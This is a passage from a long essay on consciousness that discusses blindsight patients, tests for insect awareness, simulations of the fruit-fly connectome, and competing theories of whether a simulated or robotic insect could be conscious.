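Most signals from the human eye travel through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. A second route goes to the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure central to Merker's theory. *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025) describes this route as the descendant of the visual system that fish, frogs and reptiles use. Someone who loses V1 on one side of the brain goes blind in the opposite half of the visual field, although the eyes and the midbrain still work.

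The neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder describes a test of the midbrain route in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*. A patient pressed a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side. Sometimes a second square appeared on his blind side, either grey or a shade of purple that the midbrain's superior colliculus cannot detect. The grey square sped up his response and made his pupils constrict more. The purple one did neither, as we would expect if the signal went through the midbrain.

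*Subcortical pathways to extrastriate visual cortex underlie residual vision following bilateral damage* describes an alternative route, a connection that bypasses V1 and runs from the thalamus to a part of the cortex that responds to motion. Among patients blind in half the visual field, only those with blindsight had a connection comparable to that of healthy people. Blindsight may use both routes, perhaps for different tasks.

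### From Helen to DB

The first convincing case was a rhesus monkey called Helen. A year after Weiskrantz removed her V1, she still seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey wondered why, since a frog sees well with its midbrain. He sat with Helen and gave her treats whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

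Yet Helen stumbled about as if in the dark when something upset or frightened her. Humphrey suspected that she doubted she could see, but he couldn't ask her.

Weiskrantz could ask DB, a man who had lost half his visual field in an operation on his visual cortex, what he saw. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises the experiments. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, they landed only roughly in the right place. He was much more accurate when he pointed with a finger, especially with larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance. DB protested that he was only guessing, and according to Humphrey, nobody was more surprised by the results than him.

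Blindsight extends to emotion. De Gelder's group placed electrodes on the faces of DB and another patient, GY, to record signals to the muscles used in smiling and frowning. Pictures of happy or fearful people produced matching signals even when shown on the patients' blind side, and did so faster than pictures the patients consciously saw. So a picture can trigger at least the bodily part of an emotional response in someone who denies seeing it.

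### TN in the corridor

DB could still see in half of his visual field, but a patient known as TN lost V1 on both sides. He had two strokes, 36 days apart, at the age of 52, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*. In a test described in *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, researchers showed him small white circles, some of them flickering, at 64 positions on a screen, and he could not report any of them.

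A researcher first noticed TN's blindsight when he smiled back at them. Three years later, someone was guiding TN down a corridor when he moved, apparently to avoid a collision. So de Gelder and her colleagues filled a long corridor with boxes, chairs and other office clutter and filmed him walking through it, an experiment reported in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*. He squeezed between a wastepaper basket and the wall, went around a camera tripod and hit nothing. Afterwards he insisted that he had simply walked along the hallway, and he didn't know that he had avoided anything.

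One of the mechanical cockroach's three tasks is to cross a cluttered floor. If TN's report is accurate, a human brain can steer a body around obstacles without any visual experience of them.

### Unconscious sight or faint sight

The patient's report that he does not see may be inaccurate. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is very degraded conscious vision, and that patients are too cautious to call it seeing.

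Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgments, shows how caution could produce the usual results. Suppose the patient's visual system produces a variable amount of evidence that a light has flashed. The evidence follows a bell curve, and a real flash raises its average by one standard deviation. A very cautious patient says "yes" only when the evidence is at least three standard deviations above the no-flash average. He will report about 2 per cent of the flashes. But if the experimenter asks which of two moments contained the flash, he only has to pick the moment with more evidence, so his caution doesn't matter. His chance of being right is

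Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below x standard deviations above its average, and √2 is the spread of the difference between two equally noisy measurements. So the same faint signal leads him to deny nearly every flash and yet to guess right three times out of four.

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in the same year. They accepted that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but held that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than we would expect from the patient's ability to discriminate. They also questioned whether a strict criterion always concerns what the patient is willing to say, since it could be part of perception itself. In the example, the brain might turn a signal into an experience only when the evidence is three standard deviations above average. The patient's "no" would then correctly describe what he experienced, but his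 answers would be exactly the same, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

Asking patients for more detail helps, but it hasn't settled whether they consciously see what they discriminate. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the typical findings of blindsight in a patient called GR. A further experiment suggested that she was conscious of what she discriminated, though her vision was severely degraded. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient called SL on orientation, colour, contrast and motion, and found that the results depended on the measure used.

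Blindsight without any experience of the stimulus now looks less common than the classic cases suggested. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (December 2025), all eight patients sometimes reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field. Four did so in more than a tenth of the trials, with remarks such as "I could sense there was movement". The other four did so less often, and some of their reports arose because they had moved their eyes and looked straight at the stimulus. A sense that something moved is not necessarily visual. Weiskrantz came to distinguish blindsight without any awareness (type 1) from blindsight with residual awareness (type 2).

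Even TN turned out to have some awareness. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna report in *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024) that he could pick out coloured objects, particularly red ones. In one test, described by Young in *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* (2025), an experimenter put a red and a green Lego block on a table and asked TN to reach for the red one. He said this was impossible because he couldn't see any blocks. Asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here" and grasped the red block in a single movement. With other objects he sometimes needed up to a minute, turning them over at different distances from his eyes until, he said, the colour suddenly "pierced" his eye.

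This makes TN a poor example of someone with no visual experience. But an experience that takes up to a minute of effort to produce could hardly have guided him around a tripod as he walked. Phillips could answer that TN had other faint experiences in the corridor, of shapes or movement, and didn't recognise them as sight. That is possible, because TN thinks of himself as blind and may discount anything odd. Even then, he avoided obstacles far better than he could describe them, and Michel and Lau's weaker claim requires only that kind of gap.

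### Trouble for the midbrain theory

Klein and Barron argue that insects are conscious because their brains perform the same functions as the vertebrate midbrain. In blindsight, the midbrain is intact and probably guides patients' movements, but they report no visual experience. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* lists this among the main objections to Merker's midbrain theory, because if we believe the patients, a working midbrain is not enough for conscious vision.

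Klein and Barron answer that losing the visual cortex removes one kind of content but leaves the capacity for experience intact. This fits TN well, since he could hear, feel the floor and talk about his day. Premise 3 is the claim that having a self-other model and acting on it makes a creature conscious. It only requires that TN be conscious of something.

This answer raises a problem whether or not the tripod was in TN's self-other model. If it was, the model located the tripod relative to his moving body, and he acted on that information without experiencing the tripod. Something besides the model must then determine which of its contents a person experiences, and an insect or a robot might lack it. If the tripod was not in the model, some other mechanism steered him around it. This protects premise 3 but weakens premise 2, because a machine could cross a cluttered floor using only that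 other mechanism. A defender of premise 2 can still say that avoiding obstacles doesn't involve choosing between needs.

Phillips's view provides a better defence of the midbrain theory. If TN saw the tripod faintly, blindsight is no longer a case in which the midbrain works without experience. Young similarly suggests that the non-cortical route might allow some awareness in his colour vision. The rival anatomy could also help, because if blindsight depends mostly on the connection from the thalamus to the motion area, it shows little about the midbrain either way. But neither defence gives evidence that the midbrain produces experience, since faint vision in a person with so much remaining cortex could depend on that cortex.

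### Patients who wait for someone to ask

A person with blindsight is a poor model of a creature that experiences nothing. The patient understands the instructions, wants to help the experimenter and can feel embarrassed about guessing. All of this may be conscious, and it supplies the goals that the patient uses the unseen information to pursue. TN had a conscious reason to walk down the corridor even if he didn't see what was in it.

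Patients also make little use of blindsight on their own. DB guessed only because Weiskrantz pressed him to. De Gelder writes that TN will depend on his white cane until he is convinced that he can see without knowing it. More than seven years after his strokes, researchers found that he still needed someone to guide him. A cockroach that needed prompting to use its senses would starve even with food nearby.

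*Unconscious knowledge* argues, by contrast, that navigation shows a kind of autonomy, because a patient steps around a chair without being told to, whereas an experimenter imposes the task of choosing between an X and an O. The sidestep does show autonomy, and TN's first one was entirely spontaneous. But the journey as a whole shows less of it, because avoiding a chair is a small correction to a plan the person already has.

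Helen is the better example of unprompted action. Nobody told her which peanut to pick up, and by the end she was choosing her own way around the arena. But she had years of practice, and she couldn't report whether she saw anything. The patients who can report seeing nothing rarely act unprompted. Blindsight therefore shows that a conscious creature may use some information without experiencing it, or with very little experience of it. It doesn't show that a creature could live that way all the time, with every sense and every need.

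### Humphrey's conscious but unfeeling bee

Humphrey makes the larger claim that most animals have something like blindsight in all their senses. To explain how they manage, he distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. In cognitive consciousness, selected information is available to a central process, which can compare it and make decisions for the whole animal. This is close to access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness, which he also calls sentience, adds a felt quality. In his scheme, worms and jellyfish are unconscious. Bees, octopuses and frogs are cognitively conscious but not sentient, while parrots, dogs and humans are both.

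Humphrey would presumably group cockroaches with bees, as animals that behave intelligently without phenomenal consciousness. He also says that artificial intelligence already includes versions of cognitive consciousness.

Humphrey reached this view after rewatching his old films of Helen. In one, she comes to an obstacle, pauses, leans left, leans right and then goes left. In another, she prepares to reach for a peanut, finds it too far away and holds back. He thinks she could only have chosen like this if she had access to what she saw, though he assumes that seeing it felt like nothing to her. He suggests that most human patients lack this access because their remaining normal vision on one side drowns out the rest. TN has no normal vision left, and Humphrey, who examined him, says TN commented without prompting on what was in front of him.

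On Humphrey's account, feeling began as bodily action. A simple ancestor wriggled one way when salt touched it and another when red light fell on it. Later animals kept a copy of the command for each wriggle, called an efference copy, and could read it to register what was happening to them. Humphrey thinks the copy had no felt quality at this stage. In some lineages the commands then stopped producing movement and went instead to the brain's map of the body, creating a loop in which activity depended on what it had been one circuit earlier. Such a loop can settle into complex patterns that keep recreating themselves, and Humphrey thinks an animal reads some of these patterns as the redness of red.

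So Humphrey rejects premise 3. An animal could track its own actions, choose between options and still feel nothing, because it lacked the right kind of loop. He admits that his sequence of steps is "something of a try-on".

His reasons for leaving out insects are weaker than his reasons for separating the two kinds of consciousness. He thinks sentience arrived with warm-blooded animals, partly because nerves conduct about 5 per cent faster for each extra degree, and faster signals make a loop easier to sustain. Warming a nerve from 15 to 37 degrees would make its signals about 2.9 times as fast (1.05²²). But the delay in a loop also depends on its length, which is short in an insect's tiny brain, and bumblebees warm themselves up to fly.

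Humphrey's other reason is behavioural. He expects sentient animals, for instance, to seek out sensations for their own sake and to have a robust sense of self. Bumblebees that roll balls without a sugar reward may be seeking sensations in this way. He would probably say that one such sign can't settle whether they are sentient, and he is right that his signs have to be taken together.

The comparison with Helen is also weaker than it looks. Humphrey argues that if it felt like nothing for her to see with her midbrain, it feels like nothing for a frog to see with its own. But Helen's midbrain had developed alongside a visual cortex that handled most of her vision, while a frog relies on its midbrain for vision all its life, so her case is a poor guide to whether seeing feels like anything to a frog.

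### Birch's cluster of abilities

Birch's facilitation hypothesis is that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities easier to use. The hypothesis needs evidence from humans about which abilities belong in the cluster, and Birch proposes three candidates in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*.

People may need awareness to learn across a time gap. In an experiment by Clark and Squire, people heard a tone, and a second later a puff of air hit one eye. They learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. People distracted by another task could still learn when the tone continued until the puff arrived, though other researchers dispute whether even that happens without awareness. Honeybees can learn that a smell predicts sugar about five seconds later, but it is hard to be sure that the smell has gone by then, and the bees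 haven't been shown to learn the length of the gap. Bumblebees do learn intervals in a different task. They wait longer before extending their tongues when a second helping of sugar comes after 36 seconds rather than 6.

Another candidate is adapting quickly when a rule reverses. Travers and colleagues showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear. When a pattern shown afterwards kept people from consciously seeing the arrowheads, the arrowheads still biased their responses in the direction they pointed. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned what they predicted, and changed their responses within 100 trials when the rule changed. When the colour that has nectar is reversed, bees easily learn the new rule in fewer than 100 trials.

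The last is learning that links different senses. Bumblebees that had learned to find sugar at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns they could see. The human evidence is less clear. One study found that people could link names and pictures they perceived unconsciously, but some of them may have heard a sound without recognising it as a name.

A bee with all three abilities might still use them unconsciously, so Birch adds masking, in which a second stimulus stops people from consciously seeing the one just before it. Suppose a bee sees a blue disc very briefly, immediately followed by a checkerboard. If the checkerboard stops the bee from learning that blue predicts sugar five seconds later, the bee may not have detected the disc. But if the bee can still learn that blue predicts sugar when the sugar comes immediately, it must have detected the disc. If the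 checkerboard also prevents rapid reversal and links between the senses, the bee keeps and loses the same abilities as people do when they stop seeing something consciously. Birch also wants to know whether the abilities tend to evolve together across species. When he wrote, nobody had tested how masking affected them in bees.

One problem is that the abilities in the cluster may be harder than the ones outside it. A weak signal could be enough for an easy task but not for three difficult ones, even without a division between conscious and unconscious perception. Birch asks researchers to hold difficulty constant, but this is hard to do when we don't know which tasks an animal finds difficult. Dimming the disc as well as masking it would help. If dimming caused the abilities to fail one by one while masking removed them all together, difficulty would be a poor explanation.

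Blindsight also offers a way to test, in humans, whether some kinds of learning require consciousness. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg think that a flexible, open-ended kind of learning is the mark of basic consciousness. In *Consciousness* they predict that people with blindsight will fail tasks requiring it when the stimuli fall in the blind region, but may still manage simpler learning. Some results complicate predictions like this. Humphrey cites work by Takashi Isa and colleagues suggesting that monkeys with blindsight can use working memory and learn associations. *Audiovisual Association Learning in the Absence of Primary Visual Cortex* reports an experiment in which TN had to learn pairings of sounds with growing or shrinking discs. Success at such tasks could mean that these abilities don't need conscious perception, or that blindsight is a little conscious, so how we interpret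 the test depends on what we think blindsight is.

### Why the test suits insects better than machines

An engineer who knew about the cluster could build a robot to pass the test, but a robot might also pass by accident. For example, a robot might have a single short-term memory that takes a tenth of a second to store an image. It would use this memory to learn across a gap, revise a rule and link a sight to a sound, while a simpler circuit linked events that happen together. A second image that arrived too soon would overwrite the first before the robot had stored it. All three abilities would then fail while the simpler learning survived. The robot would pass because the three abilities share a memory, although nobody designed it with consciousness in mind.

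The same could be true of a bee, but biology gives some support for inferring that a bee has experiences. Bees and humans are both evolved animals with nervous systems made of similar cells, and in humans the pattern does go with experience. Birch treats the cluster as a set of symptoms, which are evidence of a disease but not the disease itself. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash and a fever because she knows what usually causes them in people. A doll with red spots and a heater inside would show the same signs, but they wouldn't be evidence of measles because they have a different cause.

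Failing the test would also mean less for a machine than for an animal. A robot's camera can store every image separately, so that a checkerboard never interferes with the disc shown before it, and each ability might have its own memory. Such a robot would show no difference between masked and unmasked perception. Birch's hypothesis is about what conscious perception does in creatures that also perceive unconsciously, so it can't be used to tell whether such a robot perceives everything consciously or nothing consciously.

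## A fruit fly's brain run on a computer

Beer's simulated cockroach and the walking robot reaCog behave somewhat like insects because engineers designed their controllers for that purpose. Since 2024, neuroscientists have also been able to simulate a real insect's whole brain from its wiring and see what it does.

### What the map contains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented one for the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly. Another team had already cut the brain into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

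The map contains 139,255 neurons of more than 8,400 types. It also contains 54.5 million synapses, the points where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another. Earlier complete maps covered a worm with about 300 neurons and a young fly larva with about 3,000. For each neuron in the adult fly, the map includes a prediction of the main chemical it releases, which usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it signals to.

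More than half of the neurons lie entirely within the parts of the brain that process vision. Only 1,303 run from the brain down to the nerve cord. Merker thinks a bottleneck like this is why a brain needs a single best estimate of its situation. The map can't show whether the fly computes one, but it does show that nearly every neuron in the central brain is close to at least one sense. The exceptions are in the central complex, where neurons mostly exchange signals among themselves. We would expect this if the central complex combines information from elsewhere, as Klein and Barron say, but the map doesn't show what the signals represent.

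The map also has gaps. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues could match fewer than half of the receiving ends to an identified neuron. They also left out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one cell to the next, because the images were not sharp enough to show them.

### Making the map fire

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this wiring into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They used one of the simplest models of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which the voltage *v* follows

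T dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

Here v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. T is 20 milliseconds and determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Shortly afterwards, it raises or lowers g in every neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust. The rest came from the map or earlier research.

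Under these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. Only about one in 170 of the map's connections with at least five synapses has more than 100, so a neuron usually fires because many inputs arrive close together. All the model neurons have the same properties, and none fires without input.

### Predictions about feeding and grooming

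A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then tested the model's predictions on living flies, which they had genetically modified so that light would switch on one chosen type of neuron. Of 106 types, the model predicted that 11 would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but a model that always predicted no response would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were consistent with experiments.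 Without this screen the figure was 84 per cent, which is a better guide to the model's predictive ability.

Some of the model's predictions were surprising. It predicted that taste neurons known as Ir94e would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis, although researchers had thought these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. It also predicted that, unlike bitter tastes, the neurons would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions were correct in living flies.

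The model also did well on grooming. A fly cleans its antennae when something disturbs them. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in this cleaning, the first group through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the neuron, apparently because the second also excites neurons that inhibit it. Recordings from flies showed the same difference.

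The model also failed to predict the effects of some neurons. Activating one type makes real flies extend the proboscis but did nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this type works by silencing a neuron that suppresses the response, and in the model that neuron is already silent. Another type seems to act through neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model leaves out.

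### Adding a body

Several laboratories had meanwhile built simulated fly bodies. Pavan Ramdya's group at EPFL, a Swiss university, made one called NeuroMechFly that can see, smell and cross rough ground. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another, whose walking and flying are controlled by a network trained on data from real flies.

In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the San Francisco company Eon Systems explains how it joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly. When the simulated fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the matching sensory neurons fire in the brain model. After 15 milliseconds of brain activity, the program reads a few hand-picked neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain and translates their firing into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Ready-made controllers in the body then compute the leg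 movements. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. In the company's video, the fly walks to a piece of banana, stops to clean itself and eats.

The chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he added that nobody knows what its experience is, but that the company takes the possibility seriously.

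Outside researchers were much less impressed. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn commands into steps in a real fly. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with walking already built in can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation wants researchers to check instead whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

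The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. They connected a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, so a walking body is almost no evidence that the brain model is right. Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, conceded that his company's fly is not a full copy. None of this undermines his team's 2024 results, which they had checked in living flies.

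A more recent preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, addresses part of this problem. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a different map, which covers both the brain and the nerve cord of one fly. They simulated 172,433 neurons with the settings from Shiu's model, without any training. Smells activated the sensory neurons, and the firing of the leg motor neurons set the gait of a NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas in which walls partly blocked the way to 32 sources of odour.

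With the real wiring, the flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the flies reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the figure was 2 per cent. So in this simulation, unlike Eon's, we know that a scrambled brain in the same body usually fails.

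Fixed rules still helped to control the body. One converted motor-neuron firing into steps, and another adjusted the fly's turns using the output of the mushroom bodies, its centres for learning about smells. Stimulating a well-known steering neuron on one side turns a real fly towards that side, but in the model the extra leg activity this causes seems to turn the fly away.

### What the simulations leave out

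Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, and only seven met all their criteria. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that makes a fly leap away from an approaching object. In the model, it fired when it should have but couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the model lacked the electrical part of that connection found in real flies. The pathway worked once the researchers added that part by hand.

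The simulated flies can learn only in a limited way. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that lets dopamine weaken certain synapses in the mushroom bodies, and after training, the flies turned away from a smell they had previously approached. But with the wiring as mapped, any smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that should distinguish one smell from another, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The simulated flies could learn about a particular smell only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength.

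The simulation's most important omission for the cockroach question is internal needs. In a living fly, hunger changes how sensitive the sugar-sensing neurons are, and thirst does the same for the water-sensing ones. Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly largely lacks hunger, satiety, mating state, hormones and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond). Its fly eats because there is sugar under its feet, and would presumably do so however much it had already eaten, whereas Beer's simulated cockroach, with only 78 neurons, stopped eating when it was full.

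These simulations don't yet have the behavioural intelligence of a fly, let alone a cockroach, because the simulated fly has no needs to weigh against each other. They also don't test whether flexible choice requires a self-other model.

### If the copy were complete

Suppose future researchers supply everything the copy still lacks, and it then behaves exactly like a fly, in a simulated world or a tiny robot. Suppose also that living flies are conscious, since otherwise there would be no experience to copy. If a fly's brain contains a self-other model, the copy contains it too. The copy would therefore test premise 3, the claim that having such a model and acting on it is enough for consciousness.

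Functionalists would say that the copy is conscious. They hold that a mental state depends on what causes it and what it causes in turn, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers defends a version of this view, on which the same fine-grained organisation brings the same experience. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded gradually, the person would at some stage sincerely describe a bright red tomato while hardly experiencing any colour. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the experience would stay the same.

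This argument is somewhat weaker for a fly. As far as anyone knows, a fly has no opinions about its own experience, so it would not be mistaken about that experience as it faded. A sudden disappearance would be as strange as before, but a gradual one is easier to accept.

Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, use similar reasoning to argue that a simulated animal could be conscious. (This is Achim Schilling, not the Schilling who worked on reaCog.) They think consciousness depends on a continuous loop between a mind, a body and surroundings, and that all three could be virtual. They point out that complex cognition evolved separately in mammals, birds and octopuses, whose brains have very different layouts. But all these animals think with living neurons, so the comparison shows that the layout can vary but is little evidence that the material can. Schilling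 and Krauss also point out that people with sensory implants and motor prostheses show no sign of disrupted experience. But these devices mostly replace the brain's inputs or outputs, and an opponent of functionalism would also expect that to be harmless.

### The wrong kind of hardware

According to integrated information theory, the same program could be conscious on one machine and not on another. In *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Mallatt (2021) explains that the theory identifies consciousness with a system's causal structure. Its measure, φ (phi), is the information the whole system specifies beyond what its parts specify separately.

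In a simplified example, two switches each copy the other's position at every step. The pair's present state determines its whole previous state, which is 2 bits of information. But one switch's present position gives no information about its own previous position, because it has just copied the other switch. The pair therefore specifies 2 bits more about its past than the two switches do separately. If each switch kept its own position instead, each would specify 1 bit about itself, and the difference would be 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. The theory's measure is considerably more complicated.

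The neurons in a fly's brain act on each other physically, and many of their signals travel in loops. On an ordinary computer, the simulated neurons are numbers in memory. A processor fetches some of them, calculates new values and writes them back. Proponents of the theory look at the causal structure of this hardware, which is much the same whether the computer is simulating a fly's brain or calculating a payroll. They conclude that the simulation would not have the fly's experience, though a chip with the same physical connections as the fly's neurons might.

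Mallatt admires the theory's predictions about sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, but he worries that its proponents tested its long chain of reasoning against little evidence as they built it. His worry matters here because findings about brains don't directly test the step from brains to computers. A theory could correctly describe how a sleeping brain differs from a waking one and still be wrong that experience is identical to causal structure.

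Mallatt also discusses a criticism by Doerig and colleagues. Any network with loops can be replaced by one in which signals only move forward and which gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the theory, the first may be conscious but the second is not, so behaviour could never show whether the theory is right about either. Mallatt replies that a forward-only network is so inefficient and fragile that natural selection would never produce one. This is a good reply for insects but not for machines, because an engineer can choose to build an inefficient network. If the theory is correct, a cockroach's behaviour is some evidence that the cockroach is conscious, but the same behaviour in a robot is very little evidence that the robot is.

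### Bodies that have to stay alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things can be conscious, a view called biological naturalism. As Schilling and Krauss describe his reasoning, the brain constantly predicts what is happening in the world and inside the body, and the experience of being a self comes from the predictions it uses to regulate the body. When a living fly runs low on sugar, the cells that detect the shortage are themselves in danger. In the simulation, the sugar level is a number, and the computer keeps running whatever the number is. A programmer could delete the simulated fly when the number reached zero, as Beer's program did, but the danger would then depend on a rule someone chose to add.

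Schilling and Krauss ask which properties of life are supposed to matter. They also cite Bender and colleagues, who compared experts' definitions of life and found a continuous range of overlapping views. The lack of a sharp boundary is not a serious problem, since day and night don't have one either. The question of which properties matter is harder to answer. If the important property is regulating a body, a virtual body could do that too. If it is metabolism, Seth needs to explain why burning sugar should produce experience when calculating doesn't. He could say that a neuron signals and keeps itself alive through a single process, and that a program reproducing only the signals doesn't copy that process.

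Everything that people confidently call conscious is alive and has a nervous system organised in a particular way, so these examples don't favour Seth over the functionalists. A robot that had to find its own fuel and rebuild its worn-out parts would be a difficult case for him, because it would have a body to maintain but wouldn't be made of cells.

### Storms and calculators

The philosopher John Searle popularized a more general objection. A computer can simulate a storm in great detail, but nothing inside the computer gets wet. By the same reasoning, a simulated brain need not feel anything.

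The usual reply is that thinking may be more like calculation than like weather. A simulated calculator really adds, and its answers are as good as a physical calculator's. Preserving Hope mentions software that lets a laptop run old Nintendo console games, and someone who wins such a game on the laptop has really won it. Some things are nothing more than patterns of operations, so an accurate simulation of one is another example of it.

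Behavioural intelligence is like a calculator's arithmetic, which a simulation really performs. If the copied fly steered a robot to a real drop of syrup, it would have found food. Experience could be like arithmetic or like a storm's wetness, which a simulation doesn't reproduce, and the comparison with storms gives no independent reason to think it is like wetness. Searle's objection does show that we can't infer experience from an accurate simulation alone. But to show that the copy feels nothing, a critic also has to say what the simulation leaves out, as integrated information theory and biological naturalism both try to do.

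### Which machines could forage without feeling

If real cockroaches are conscious, the three positive theories disagree about which machines could match them without being conscious:

| Machine | Functionalism | Integrated information theory | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot with a complete copy of a cockroach's brain on an ordinary computer | Conscious | Lacks the cockroach's experience | Not conscious |
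| The same robot, with chips that have the same physical connections as the neurons | Conscious | Probably conscious | Not conscious |
| A robot that forages equally well with very different circuits | Depends on what the circuits do | Depends on the hardware, but not conscious if signals only move forward | Not conscious |

Biological naturalists think a robot with a self-other model still wouldn't be conscious, because it isn't alive. According to integrated information theorists, it could be conscious only if its hardware had the right causal structure. Both groups can therefore accept premise 2, that flexible choice requires such a model, and still think an unconscious mechanical cockroach is possible.

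People who think experience depends on the fine details of how neurons interact can say that a robot with different circuits might feel nothing. A functionalist who accepts premise 3 can't make that argument, because they think the self-other model is enough for consciousness, in whatever form a machine has it. On that view, a machine could be as intelligent as a cockroach without being conscious only if it didn't need the model, which would make premise 2 false.
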